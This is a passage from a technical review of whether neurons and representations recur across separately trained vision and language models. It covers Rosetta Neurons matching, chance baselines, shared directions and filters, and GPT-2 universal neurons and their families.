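| BigGAN, StyleGAN-XL | Convolutional generator | Producing ImageNet-like images |
| StyleGAN2 | Convolutional generator | Producing images of cats or of horses |

The generators are GANs, which turn a list of random numbers (the latent code) into an image. Each comparison pairs a generator with one of the five other models. The program records the activations of the generator's units while it produces 1,600 images, then gives those images to the other model.

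The search covers all layers, so two units may have activation maps of different sizes. The program enlarges the smaller map by interpolation and computes the Pearson correlation over all images and positions. It uses activations after the ReLU or GELU, so the units from the two transformers are MLP neurons, not coordinates of the residual stream.

Two units from different models count as a match if each is among the K units in its own model that correlate most with the other. In the earlier example of two networks with three units each, K = 1 would match A1 with B1 and A3 with B3. A2 would have no match, because it correlates most with B1, which correlates more with A1. K = 2 would also match A2 with B1, and even with B2, although A2 and B2 correlate at only 0.3. The 2023 team used K = 5 and set no minimum correlation.

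To find units common to more than two models, they kept the generator units that had a match in every other model. Several of these often had similar activation maps, so they grouped those that were mutual neighbours and counted each group as one concept. This typically gave about 50 concepts. For the ImageNet class "tench", a fish, the concepts include the fish, a person's head, hand and shirt, and properties that are harder to name, such as contour, shading and skin tone.

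The paper does not give the share of units these concepts account for. A transformer the size of DINO-ViT has 12 layers of 3,072 MLP neurons, or 36,864 in total, so fifty neurons would be 0.14% of them. The true share is higher if a concept covers several units. It also depends on the images, since the team compiled separate dictionaries for individual ImageNet classes.

### How many matches chance would produce

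Requiring both units to choose each other sounds strict, but it does not exclude chance matches. Suppose that two networks have N units each and that all the correlations between them are independent random numbers. With K = 1, a pair is a match if its correlation is the largest of the 2N − 1 values in its row and column, which has a probability of 1/(2N − 1). There are N² pairs, so the expected number of matches is

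N² / (2N − 1) ≈ N/2

About half the units would have a partner even though the networks are unrelated. If a generator unit needed a match in each of five models of the same size, about one in 32 would still qualify, and more would qualify with K = 5.

Real correlations are not independent, so the chance level has to be measured. The 2023 team reported no such baseline, but they warned that correlation could produce spurious matches. In their example, StyleGAN-XL and DINO-ResNet50 units both responded where a dog's tongue would normally be, although the tongue was not visible.

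Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, added the missing controls to a later version of the search. They matched MLP neurons in vision transformers with those in diffusion transformers, which generate images from noise, using K = 1 and 50,000 generated images. The earlier method had failed on diffusion models, but this time they used models that produce an image in one step. Untrained networks gave very few matches. As a second control, they shuffled one trained network's activations so that each correlation compared responses to different inputs, which left about 20 to 100 matches.

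Those numbers are tiny for vision models with 40,000 to 600,000 neurons, and far below N/2, probably because a few neurons are the nearest neighbour of many others but can each match only one of them. The controls suggest that the matches in trained networks are unlikely to be due to chance. They do not validate the 2023 count, which came from other models, a looser rule and far fewer images. In one pair of models, the 2026 team found that the set of matches had stabilised by 50,000 images, about 30 times as many as were used in 2023, though a search within a single class may need fewer.

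The 2026 paper also followed the number of matches R as the number of neurons x grew, and fitted

R = c x^α

For vision models, the exponent α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. At that rate, a model with 600,000 neurons would have 4 to 7 times as many matches as one with 40,000, but the share of its neurons that matched would be only 26 to 44% as large. The curves fit closely, but each pair of model families has only three to five sizes, and the largest models are paired with generators from different families. DINOv3, a recent model family, showed no clear trend. Dravid and colleagues suspect the cause is a training constraint that ties its intermediate representations to statistics from earlier in training.

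They also asked GPT-5.4 to judge whether each neuron responds to a single visual feature, based on the 20 images that activate it most. In OpenCLIP, a family of models trained on captioned images, the proportion of neurons judged to respond to a single feature rose with model size among matched neurons and fell among the rest. GPT-5.4's judgments are imperfect. When it predicted which of ten new images would activate a neuron, it was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

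### Editing images through the matched units

A unit could correlate with beer in a glass without contributing to how the generator draws beer. The 2023 team tried to show more than correlation by editing generated images. They changed the activation maps of matched units by hand, for example by shifting them sideways, enlarging them or lowering them to their minimum, and the picture changed accordingly. Lowering one or two chosen maps emptied a beer glass, reduced the flow of a fountain or removed food from a plate.

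However, they made these edits by searching for a new latent code, over 500 optimisation steps, that would make the generator produce the edited maps by itself. They did not set the units directly because they had found that direct changes left artefacts in large GANs. A new code changes every unit in the network. If a unit was active when beer appeared but did not help produce it, a search for a code that keeps that unit's activation low would still tend to find an image without beer. The edits therefore show that the units track the content closely, but not that they produce it. They provide no causal evidence about the classifiers and self-supervised models, because nobody changed units in those models.

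A separate test shows that the matches hold for real photographs. The team used StyleGAN-XL to reconstruct 5,000 ImageNet images, first optimizing only for perceptual similarity and then also rewarding agreement between its units and the matching units in the other models. The reward raised the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of pixel accuracy, from 13.99 to 15.42 decibels. Units that matched only on the generator's own images would probably not have helped.

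### Directions that recur across networks

Other large comparisons looked for shared structure that need not line up with individual units. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2024) used linear regression to predict each principal component of a layer's activity from the activations of each other network, then averaged the accuracy on held-out images across those networks. A score near 1 means that the other networks contain the same direction, possibly spread over many units.

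The analysis covered three sets of trained networks: 20 ResNet-18 networks with different seeds, 19 ImageNet classifiers with different architectures, and 9 ResNet-50 networks with different training tasks. Of more than 200,000 components, most had scores near zero, and a small minority scored close to 1. That minority appeared at every depth and in all three sets. The low scores are compatible with the fairly high linear alignment that other researchers found between networks. Most components carry very little of a layer's variance, so two layers can share most of their variance even when few of their components match, and this count gives every component equal weight.

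Some directions in untrained networks also had high scores, because photographs have regularities that remain after random filtering. A high score therefore does not prove that training produced the direction. In scans of eight people looking at 872 photographs, brain activity predicted the shared directions of trained networks much better than those of untrained ones. Keeping fewer than ten shared directions per network preserved most of its similarity to the brain.

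Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, compared 162 pretrained models and avoided the models' own axes altogether. They showed each model 22,248 photographs from 1,854 object categories and recorded the activity of its second-to-last layer. From this they built a table S of how similar the model's responses are for every pair of images, and approximated it as

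S ≈ WWᵀ

where W has a row for each image, 50 columns and no negative entries. Suppose that a model treats two dogs as identical, two cups as identical, and dogs and cups as completely different. Two columns then reproduce S exactly: (1, 1, 0, 0) for the dogs and (0, 0, 1, 1) for the cups. Each column, or dimension, is a list of how strongly every image belongs to some group.

These dimensions recur across models in the study, but the results can't show whether any individual unit does, because rotating a layer's units leaves S unchanged. Mahner and colleagues matched the 50 dimensions of each model one-to-one with those of every other model and averaged the squared cosine similarities. Because the dimensions have no negative entries, even unrelated ones overlap somewhat, so they corrected each score by shuffling the images in one model, which set chance agreement to about zero. Scores across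 all 8,100 dimensions ranged from 0.0003 to 0.54. Repeated runs of the method on a single model agreed at a median of 0.84, so even the most widespread dimension recurred far from perfectly. Untrained networks scored near zero.

People who looked at the top images for a sample of dimensions found no common theme in 78% of the least shared dimensions and 4% of the most shared. Most of the widely shared dimensions grouped objects by meaning, such as animals or food. In AlexNet, the units that matched best were edge and colour filters. The two results come from different layers, and the later study used an image set with 12 photographs of every category, which favours dimensions that sort by category.

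Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single design choice accounts for how much a model shares with the others. This seems too strong for the training task. Models can have similar scores after many kinds of training, but a narrow task lowers them. The study included 25 ResNet-50 networks that learned different tasks from the same images. Average scores for the groups of tasks ranged from 0.05 to 0.12, compared with a median of 0.22 for the full set of models, and networks trained to classify objects or scenes shared more than those trained, for example, to remove noise.

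### Weights and filters that recur

Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, compared the weights of convolutional networks based on VGG. If wᵢ is the list of incoming weights of unit i, and a layer has n units, the covariance of the weights (leaving aside their mean) is

C = (1/n) Σ wᵢwᵢᵀ

Its leading eigenvectors are the input directions to which the layer as a whole is most sensitive. They can recur even when no individual unit does. For example, two units with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same C as two units with weights (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. This is the earlier example of a shared subspace, expressed in terms of weights.

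Guth and Ménard first rotated one network's activations to fit the other's, because the weights of a layer refer to the units of the layer before. They then measured the cosine similarity of the two covariances and rescaled it:

score = (similarity − rotated) / (resampled − rotated)

Here "rotated" is the similarity between a covariance and a randomly rotated copy of itself. "Resampled" is the similarity between that covariance and an estimate from a new random set of units with the same statistics. A score of 0 means no more agreement than a random rotation gives, and a score of 1 means as much agreement as a finite number of units allows.

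Networks trained from different seeds had very similar covariances. So did networks trained on different sets of photographs, including two sets of 100 ImageNet classes with no class in common, although the similarity weakened in the deeper layers. The similarity score fell to about 0.2 when networks trained on random labels were compared with normally trained ones. Both kinds were trained on ImageNet images, so the images alone do not determine what recurs. Networks trained on two different sets of random labels still resembled each other up to the fifth layer.

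The spatial part of the weights was far less sensitive to training. Guth and Ménard separated the pattern each filter applies across the image from the way it mixes channels. They found nearly the same set of spatial patterns in all layers after the first, for several filter sizes and datasets, even when networks were trained on random labels.

A depthwise separable network applies one small spatial filter to each channel and mixes the channels in a separate step. In *Unveiling the Unseen* (2024), Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues clustered millions of these filters from various models and found a few groups that resemble differences of Gaussians (a blurred spot minus a wider one) or their derivatives. In a later paper, *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs* (2025), Babaiee and colleagues report that these groups covered over 95% of the filters in ConvNeXtV2 and 90% in ConvNeXt.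 They reduce the set to eight filters and describe most of the thousands of trained filters as af + b, where f is one of the eight and a and b are numbers.

Filter shapes recur here. Thousands of channels share the same eight shapes, so two channels with the same shape may or may not detect the same thing, depending on what the mixing steps have put into each channel.

To support its claim, the group fixed the depthwise filters to eight patterns before training, and the networks lost little accuracy on ImageNet (*We Need Far Fewer Unique Filters than We Thought*, 2024). *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) reports similarly small losses with idealised Gaussian versions. These tests show that eight patterns are enough, but not that networks need these particular eight. Guth and Ménard cite work by Cazenavette and colleagues (2022) in which networks performed about as well as usual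 with spatial filters frozen at their random starting values. The clustering is better evidence that training favours these shapes.

### Vision transformers and convolutional networks

The design of convolutional layers might alone lead networks to learn similar units. Vision transformers lack that design and can exchange information between distant patches from the first layer. If transformers shared units with convolutional networks, the training images would be a more likely cause than convolution.

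*From Colors to Classes* (2025) compares labelled units in ResNet50 with those in several vision transformers. In both, colour units are most common in early layers and object units in late ones, though ResNet50 has more texture units in the middle layers. This is only evidence of a general tendency, because two networks could have the same mix of categories without any matching units.

Mahner and colleagues compared 34 convolutional networks, 21 transformers, 6 MLP-Mixers (which use neither convolution nor attention) and 3 hybrids, all trained to classify the same ImageNet images. Architecture had no significant effect on how widely the models' dimensions recurred, but given the confidence interval, it could explain up to 29% of the variation between models. The test used each model's average score, so it does not show how well transformers match convolutional networks.

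*Rosetta Neurons* has the most direct evidence that units recur across ResNets and transformers. A generator unit with a match in all five other models correlates with a channel in each of three ResNets and an MLP neuron in each of two transformers. But the paper never matches the ResNets with the transformers directly, and two units that each correlate at 0.7 with the same generator unit can be uncorrelated with each other. Some units probably do recur across the two architectures, but their number is unknown.

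The 2026 search included no convolutional networks. It found matches between transformers with different training objectives, which shows that units can recur when neither network is convolutional. Kapoor and colleagues' rotation test does not contradict this, because it did not cover MLP neurons. The matches fit the predictions of Yamins and Nayebi's theory for those neurons, but they don't confirm it. Comparisons with shuffled inputs and untrained networks show that trained neurons correspond more than expected by chance. However, randomly rotated neurons might also have produced many mutual matches, and neither Rosetta study tested them.

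## How many neurons recur across GPT-2 training runs

In their study of GPT-2, Gurnee and colleagues compared trained neurons with random axes in the same space, which the two Rosetta studies did not do. They also counted the neurons that recur, whereas an earlier study of translation networks only ranked its neurons.

### Ranking neurons in translation networks

In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) used the idea of convergent learning from the AlexNet study to find important neurons. They reasoned that a neuron probably does something useful if separately trained networks all learn it. They studied LSTMs, which predate the transformer and read a sentence one word at a time, updating a list of activations at each word. They compared the 500 neurons in the top layer of each network's encoder, the part that reads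 the source sentence.

Eighteen networks were trained on English text from United Nations documents. Fifteen translated it into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian or Spanish, and three reproduced the English. The three networks for each task learned from different sets of 500,000 sentences, so no two networks differed only in their random seed.

For each neuron, Bau and colleagues found the most strongly correlated neuron in every other network. The highest of these correlations is the neuron's MaxCorr score and the lowest is its MinCorr score. They ignored the sign of the correlation, which is reasonable for LSTMs because adjusting the weights can reverse a neuron's sign without changing the network's output. This is not possible with GPT-2's GELU neurons, and the GPT-2 study kept the sign.

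To test whether high-scoring neurons matter, the researchers set some of them to zero during translation and measured the change in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one. In an English–Spanish network, zeroing the 50 highest-ranked neurons lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, while zeroing the 50 lowest-ranked lowered it by only 2 or 3. This held for both neuron scores and when they ranked neurons by how well a weighted sum of another network's neurons predicts them. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) reports that translation networks were more sensitive to removing neurons in cross-model order than in the other orders it tested. The top 50 neurons in the cross-model ranking overlapped by less than 10% with the top 50 in rankings based on a single model. Part of the damage may reflect how active the neurons are, since zeroing a neuron with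 large activations changes more than zeroing one with small activations.

Shared directions mattered even more than shared neurons. When Bau and colleagues ranked directions by a version of canonical correlation analysis, removing the top five lowered the score by about 15 points. So some of the shared information the network depended on most did not correspond to single neurons.

Which neurons recurred also depended on the task. One neuron in an English–Arabic network responds positively to present-tense verbs and negatively to past-tense verbs. Its best match in another English–Arabic network has a correlation of 0.66, and its best match in an English–French network has a correlation of −0.69. The correlations are −0.51, −0.30 and −0.18 in the three English–Chinese networks, and −0.33, −0.19 and −0.03 in the three that copy English. Chinese does not mark tense explicitly, and a network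 can copy a sentence without working out its tense.

Bau and colleagues did not count how many neurons passed a cut-off, so their rankings don't tell us what share of neurons recurs.

### Comparing every pair of neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues applied much of the AlexNet method to transformers, including Pearson correlation and the cut-off of 0.5. They studied five GPT-2 small and five GPT-2 medium models that a Stanford group had trained from different seeds. They repeated the analysis on Pythia-160M, which has as many layers and neurons as GPT-2 small.

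GPT-2 medium has 24 layers with 4,096 MLP neurons each, or 98,304 in total. Gurnee and colleagues used one of the five models, *a*, as the reference and compared each of its neurons with every neuron in models *b* to *e*, regardless of layer. This takes about 9.7 billion correlations for each pair of models. They used 100 million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of web pages, books, scientific papers and code, and left out padding, line breaks and the marker that opens each text.

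They avoided storing all the activations by rewriting the correlation in terms of sums. For two neurons with activations x and y on n tokens,

ρ = (Σxy − n x̄ȳ) / (√(Σx² − n x̄²) √(Σy² − n ȳ²))

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. The program can update every sum as it reads the text and then discard the activations. At the end it has one total of Σxy for each pair of neurons and a few totals for each single neuron.

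As in semi-matching, several neurons in model *a* can have the same partner in another model. The recurring neurons in *a* may therefore outnumber their distinct partners in that model.

### Subtracting a rotated baseline

The best of 98,304 correlations may be fairly high even for a neuron with no real counterpart. To estimate how high, Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the activations of each layer in the other model by a random matrix R, with entries drawn from a normal distribution. This replaces the layer's 4,096 neurons with 4,096 random weighted sums of them, one for each row of R. The sums come from the same space as the neurons but don't line up with single neurons. Any two rows of R are nearly perpendicular, so R acts roughly like a random rotation. The researchers then searched the sums for the best correlation, as they had searched the original neurons.

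Random mixtures can match a neuron well when a few patterns dominate the layer. Suppose that a layer's activity consists of many uncorrelated patterns, and that one of them carries a share p of the total variance. A random mixture contains this pattern with a weight g, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation 1. Its correlation with the pattern is roughly

g√p / √(g²p + 1 − p)

Among 4,096 mixtures, the largest g is about 3.6. The best correlation is 0.11 if the pattern carries 0.1% of the variance, 0.34 if it carries 1%, and 0.77 if it carries 10%. A neuron that follows a pattern carrying 10% of the variance would correlate well with some axis in almost any set of axes, so a high correlation with a neuron in another model would be little evidence that training favours that neuron's axis.

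Excess correlation corrects for this by subtracting the best correlation among the mixtures:

excessᵢ = ¼ Σ_m [ max_j ρ(i, j) − max_j ρ̄(i, j) ]

Here i is a neuron in model *a*, and the sum runs over the four other models m. The first maximum is the best correlation between i and any neuron of m, and the second is the best correlation between i and any random mixture. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5. The invented values below illustrate the rule.

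| Neuron | Best correlation in *b*, *c*, *d*, *e* | Average | Average rotated baseline | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80, 0.76, 0.82, 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.90, 0.88, 0.92, 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.95, 0.35, 0.30, 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.33 |

Only neuron 1 is universal. Neuron 3 has an almost perfect counterpart in model *b* but poor ones elsewhere, so MaxCorr would rank it first and MinCorr would rank it last. Neuron 2 has better counterparts than neuron 1 in all four models but fails because random mixtures also match it fairly well. A neuron with a baseline above 0.5 could never pass, even with a perfect copy in every model. The share of universal neurons is therefore probably lower than the share of neurons that have a close counterpart.

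### The share above the cut-off

The numbers for GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M in the last column follow from their percentages.

| Model | Layers | MLP neurons | Universal neurons | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 36,864 | 4.16% | about 1,530 |
| GPT-2 medium | 24 | 98,304 | 1.27% | 1,253 |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 36,864 | 1.26% | about 460 |

Gurnee and colleagues report that 1.23% of neurons in GPT-2 medium are universal, but 1,253 of 98,304 neurons is 1.27%. They summarise their results as 1 to 5% of neurons. GPT-2 medium has fewer universal neurons than GPT-2 small, although it has almost three times as many neurons in total.

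They acknowledge that no principle determines the cut-off, and the choice makes a large difference. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) repeated the count on the five GPT-2 small models, using versions saved three quarters of the way through training and 5 million tokens of text. They found that 5.71% of neurons had an excess correlation above 0.5. The share was 11.33% with a cut-off of 0.4 and 2.41% with a cut-off of 0.6. Moving the cut-off by 0.1 roughly doubles or halves the result, so the "1 to 5%" figure depends on the choice of 0.5 as much as on the models.

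The two papers also combine the four comparisons differently, which may partly explain why they report 5.71% and 4.16% for the same set of models. Nandan and colleagues apply the cut-off to each pair of models and then average the percentages, while Gurnee and colleagues average the excess correlations first. A neuron with an excess of 0.6 in two models, 0.4 in the third and 0.3 in the fourth has an average of 0.475, so Gurnee and colleagues would not count it, but it would pass in two of Nandan and colleagues' four comparisons. The smaller amount of text could also matter, because if a neuron is strongly active only a few times in 5 million tokens, a few coincidences can produce a high correlation.

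### Agreement across seeds and layers

Li and colleagues matched only one pair of AlexNets, so they could not test their claim that networks learn some features only sometimes. Gurnee and colleagues had four comparison models. For each neuron in GPT-2 medium, they found its best correlation with a neuron in each of these models, then subtracted the lowest of the four values from the highest. The difference averaged 0.049 over all neurons and 0.105 over the universal ones. A neuron therefore usually has a strong counterpart in all four models or in none.

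A minority of neurons could still behave like neuron 3 in the table without changing the averages much. If 1% of neurons had a gap of 0.6 between their best and worst seed, they would add only 0.006 to the average gap, yet they would be nearly as numerous as the universal neurons. Gurnee and colleagues plotted the highest correlation against the lowest for every neuron and saw relatively little variation, but they did not count the exceptions. Counting them would test Li and colleagues' claim directly.

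Gurnee and colleagues also recorded which layer of each other model contained the best match for every neuron in model *a*. The matches were concentrated in layers at about the same depth, as in Kapoor and colleagues' comparison of vision networks. If matches fell at random, each layer of model *a* would have about 4% of its matches in each of the other model's 24 layers.

The depth result is weaker evidence about single neurons than it may seem, because layers at the same depth could carry similar information in entirely different neurons and the best match would still tend to come from the corresponding layer. Ruling this out would require checking whether the best random mixtures also come from layers at similar depth. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the result could still be useful in larger models, where one could compare each layer only with those near it. For GPT-2 medium, comparing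 each layer with its counterpart and the two neighbours would require about an eighth of the correlations.

### Comparing GPT-2 with AlexNet

The GPT-2 and AlexNet studies applied the same numerical cut-off to different quantities, so the low share in GPT-2 is not directly comparable with the 83% of first-layer AlexNet units that had a counterpart.

| | AlexNet | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates for each unit | 96 to 384, from one layer | 36,864 or 98,304, from the whole model |
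| Quantity compared with 0.5 | Correlation | Best correlation minus rotated baseline |
| Comparison networks | One | Four, averaged |
| Share above 0.5 | 83% in conv1, 8% in conv4, 35% overall | 4.16% in small, 1.27% in medium |

Subtracting the baseline lowers the share of GPT-2 neurons that count as recurring. Searching the whole model raises it, because a neuron's counterpart may be in a different layer. A larger pool of candidates also produces higher correlations by chance, but the rotated baseline uses equally many candidates, so subtracting it should remove most of that effect.

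AlexNet's conv4, at 8%, is much closer to GPT-2 than to conv1, even without any correction. Conv1 is unusual because almost every image model learns edge and colour filters in its first layer, and an average over AlexNet's five layers depends heavily on how many of them resemble conv1.

Nandan and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of the share of GPT-2 small's neurons that have a counterpart under a rule closer to the one for AlexNet. In their results, 11.33% of neurons had an excess correlation above 0.4. If those neurons have baselines of at least 0.1, their plain correlations are all above 0.5, so at least 11% of neurons would have a counterpart by the AlexNet cut-off, and more if the baselines are higher. That is above conv4's 8%, though a GPT-2 neuron's counterpart can be anywhere in the other model.

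Conversely, applying GPT-2's rule to vision networks would probably lower their shares of universal units considerably. In Kapoor and colleagues' comparison, ResNet50's best score on CIFAR-100 was 0.828 with or without rotation. Even a perfect counterpart would exceed that baseline by only 0.17, so almost no unit in such a layer could qualify as universal. Yet most people would call a correlation of 0.828 a close match. A low share of universal units can therefore mean either that units have no counterparts or that random mixtures match them almost as well as single units do.

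A like-for-like test would need vision and language networks with the same kind of unit. The MLP neurons of a vision transformer and of GPT-2 would be suitable because they have the same place in the architecture and can use the same activation function. Each side would need several models that differ only in seed, with layers of the same width. For every neuron, one would record the best plain and best rotated correlations, both within the corresponding layer and across the whole model. Choosing partners on one set of inputs and measuring their correlations on another would guard against chance matches among neurons that rarely activate. The vision half would also include the rotation test that Kapoor and colleagues did not run on the MLP neurons of vision transformers.

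Giving each GPT-2 neuron only 384 candidates, as in conv4, would equalise the search but lose most real matches, because a random sample of 384 from a layer of 4,096 has only a 9% chance of containing a particular neuron's true counterpart. It is better to keep every candidate and use the rotated baseline to account for their number. The results should also include the full distribution of scores, since the share above any one cut-off changes quickly as the cut-off moves. Even then, photographs and text could not be equated exactly, because different features may appear together more often in one than in the other.

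### Whether larger models have a smaller share

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that universal neurons may become rarer as models grow, which would explain why GPT-2 small has a larger share of them than GPT-2 medium. They note that OpenAI researchers had found fewer neurons with good natural-language explanations in larger models. However, Pythia-160M has as many neurons as GPT-2 small but almost the same share of universal neurons as GPT-2 medium, so size alone can't explain all three results.

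The training recipe alone can't explain why GPT-2 small has a higher share of recurring neurons than the other two models. GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M were trained on different text, represent word positions differently and used different numerical precision. GPT-2 small was also trained with dropout, which randomly sets some values to zero, while Pythia-160M was not. But GPT-2 medium shares all these settings with GPT-2 small, so either size and recipe both matter, or something about GPT-2 small is unusual. Gurnee and colleagues found that the neurons in GPT-2 small have weights more similar to one another than those in the other two models. If several neurons in one model do nearly the same thing and match the same neuron in another model, each is counted as recurring. This could raise the share without any additional features recurring.

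Dravid and colleagues (2026) also covered a much wider range of language models. They compared models of similar size from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families, with about 100 million to 30 billion parameters and 40,000 to 2 million MLP neurons. Gurnee and colleagues had avoided comparisons between families because different models split text into different tokens. Dravid and colleagues cut the text only where both models have a token boundary. If one model splits a word as "un" and "happy" and the other splits it as "unh" and "appy", the only shared boundaries are at the ends of the word, so they averaged each neuron's activations over the whole word.

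Two neurons counted as matched if each was the other's best match on 10 million tokens from the Pile. As in vision networks, the number of matches grew roughly as the number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At that rate, an increase from 40,000 to 2 million neurons multiplies the matches by between 7 and 15, while the share of neurons with a match falls to between 14 and 31% of its starting value. The trend also appeared when matches had to hold across three families, and when each neuron only had to be among the other's several best matches. The looser criterion matters because only one of several near-duplicate neurons can be the single best match, so an increase in duplicates could by itself have lowered the share.

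This trend does not explain the gap between the two GPT-2 models. Medium has 2.7 times as many neurons as small, so with an exponent between 0.5 and 0.7 it should have between 1.6 and 2 times as many matches and a share between 61 and 75% as large. Gurnee and colleagues found almost a fifth fewer matches in medium than in small, and a share only about 30% as large.

The two studies count matches differently, however. Dravid and colleagues set no minimum correlation and subtract no rotated baseline, so a pair can count even if the two neurons correlate weakly. Their models also differ in training data and architecture as well as seed. Larger models might share a smaller fraction of neurons because they have more room to reflect those differences, even if the fraction doesn't fall with size among models that differ only in seed. The results make it plausible that the share falls with size,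 but they don't show how steeply it falls between seeds.

### Larger models with several seeds

Gurnee and colleagues stopped at GPT-2 medium because training the same large model several times is expensive. Researchers have compared larger models across seeds, but mostly by their outputs. In *Universality of LLM mechanisms across scale and diversity*, Smith, Reddy and Schwab trained versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model that differed in initial weights, data order or data subset. The versions' output distributions differed but became more similar over training.

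Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how far models from different seeds differ in the probabilities they assign to the next token. The models became more similar early in training and then diverged. Only the larger models later converged again, and they did so slowly. This is compatible with a falling share of recurring neurons, because models can make similar predictions using different neurons.

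The openly released models in *PolyPythias* (2025) would be well suited to measuring how model size affects the number of universal neurons. They come from fifty training runs, ten for each model size. At each size, the nine additional runs use the same code, data and hyperparameters as the original Pythia model but different seeds for the initial weights and the composition of the training batches. Counting universal neurons at each size would avoid a problem in Gurnee and colleagues' study, whose three models are hard to compare because they differ in both size and training recipe. For each neuron in one run, one could also count how many of the other nine runs contain it, and so find neurons that only some seeds learn.

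Gurnee and colleagues' figure for Pythia-160M seems to be the only published count of recurring neurons across seeds of a Pythia model. Neither of the two GPT-2 counts includes a model larger than GPT-2 medium, which has about a twentieth as many neurons as the largest models Dravid and colleagues compared across families.

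## What the recurring language-model neurons do and when they form

In vision networks, the best-studied recurring units belong to families, such as the curve detectors that together cover nearly all orientations. Gurnee and colleagues looked for families among GPT-2's universal neurons and used the weights to work out how neurons affect the rest of the model. They found several recurring roles, although neurons with the same role need not respond to the same text.

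### How universal neurons differ from others

Gurnee and colleagues compared the universal neurons of GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium and Pythia-160M with the other neurons in their layers. The clearest differences are in the pre-activation, the number a neuron computes before applying GELU. For most non-universal neurons, the pre-activations over 100 million tokens roughly follow a bell curve. A universal neuron's pre-activations are usually negative and occasionally very positive. GELU turns strongly negative numbers into values near zero, so the neuron is almost inactive on most text.

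Universal neurons also tend to have a large negative input bias, which keeps them inactive unless the input is strong enough to overcome it. Their weights are unusually large. Because training penalized large weights (weight decay), Gurnee and colleagues take their size as a sign that the neurons are important.

A neuron that detects one specific thing should behave like this, whereas a neuron that adds up many unrelated influences should produce a bell curve. But the definition of a universal neuron may also contribute to the pattern. A neuron that rarely fires may account for little of its layer's variance, in which case random mixtures match it poorly and the rotated baseline subtracts little from its score. Comparing universal and non-universal neurons with similar baselines could test this.

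### Families of neurons

After inspecting many universal neurons by hand, Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred automated tests to classify them. Each test gives every token a yes-or-no label, such as whether it contains a digit, and calculates how much of a neuron's variance the label explains:

1 − [(1 − β) σ²(v | y = 0) + β σ²(v | y = 1)] / σ²(v)

Here v is the neuron's activation, y is the label, β is the share of tokens labelled yes, and σ² is the variance. Suppose a neuron outputs 4 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest. A label that is yes on exactly those tokens scores 1, because the activation doesn't vary within the yes group or the no group, and a label that is yes on only half of them scores about 0.5.

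The table lists the most common families. Layer numbers start at 0, so the last layer of GPT-2 medium is 23.

| Family | What the neurons respond to | Where they gather |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | One particular word or part of a word | First two layers |
| Alphabet (a type of unigram neuron) | A single letter and, less strongly, tokens that begin with it | Not reported separately |
| Previous-token | The token before the current one, for example whether it contains a comma | Layers 4 to 6 |
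| Position | The token's distance from the start of the text | Layers 0 to 2 |
| Syntax | Grammatical properties such as negation, plurals and verb forms | No particular layers |
| Topic | Subjects, places or types of text | Not reported |

Unigram neurons are the most common. The model already receives a vector that identifies each token, but Gurnee and colleagues suggest that this vector cannot hold all the information the model needs about a token, and that unigram neurons extend it. A common word such as "on" can have four tokens, depending on whether it is capitalized and whether a space precedes it, and some unigram neurons respond differently to these variants.

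Other language models have similar neurons in similar places. *Neurons in Large Language Models*, by Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, studied OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. In the early layers, many neurons never activated on a large, varied collection of text, and many of the others detected single tokens or short sequences of tokens. When these detectors fired, they also removed information about the token that triggered them. Gurnee and colleagues looked for position neurons using the same group's method, which measures the mutual information between a neuron's activation and the token's position, and they obtained similar results.

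Topic neurons are harder to find automatically because no list of labels covers every subject. Examples in GPT-2 medium include neurons for places in Canada, Japan and Latin America, and one that activates on medical texts. Many others activate on any text that isn't in English. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) describes a way to find such neurons mainly from the weights. In GPT-2 small, some attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, spread their attention broadly and depend little on which tokens are present. The method approximates the combined output of several such heads as a weighted sum over the surrounding text, then looks for first-layer neurons that respond to it. One neuron it found distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. The same method could be used to search the other GPT-2 seeds for a counterpart without much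 compute.

Alphabet neurons are the nearest equivalent to the curve detectors. Gurnee and colleagues found universal neurons for 18 of the 26 letters, and the other eight may have neurons that fall short of the cut-off. But letters are discrete, so two models can't divide up the alphabet at slightly different points, as two vision networks can with orientations. Alphabet neurons should therefore be easier to match across seeds. Position neurons are more like curve detectors in this respect, because each can respond to a different range of positions.

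The evidence for these families is also weaker than the evidence for the curve detectors. It consists mostly of associations between activations and labels on ordinary text. Gurnee and colleagues did not test the neurons with systematically varied inputs or rebuild them by hand, as the Circuits team had done for curves.

### Why there are near-duplicates

Many universal neurons have near-duplicates in the same model. Some letters have several alphabet neurons, and Gurnee and colleagues counted 105 neurons that respond to the marker that opens each text. Universal neurons therefore outnumber the different things they detect.

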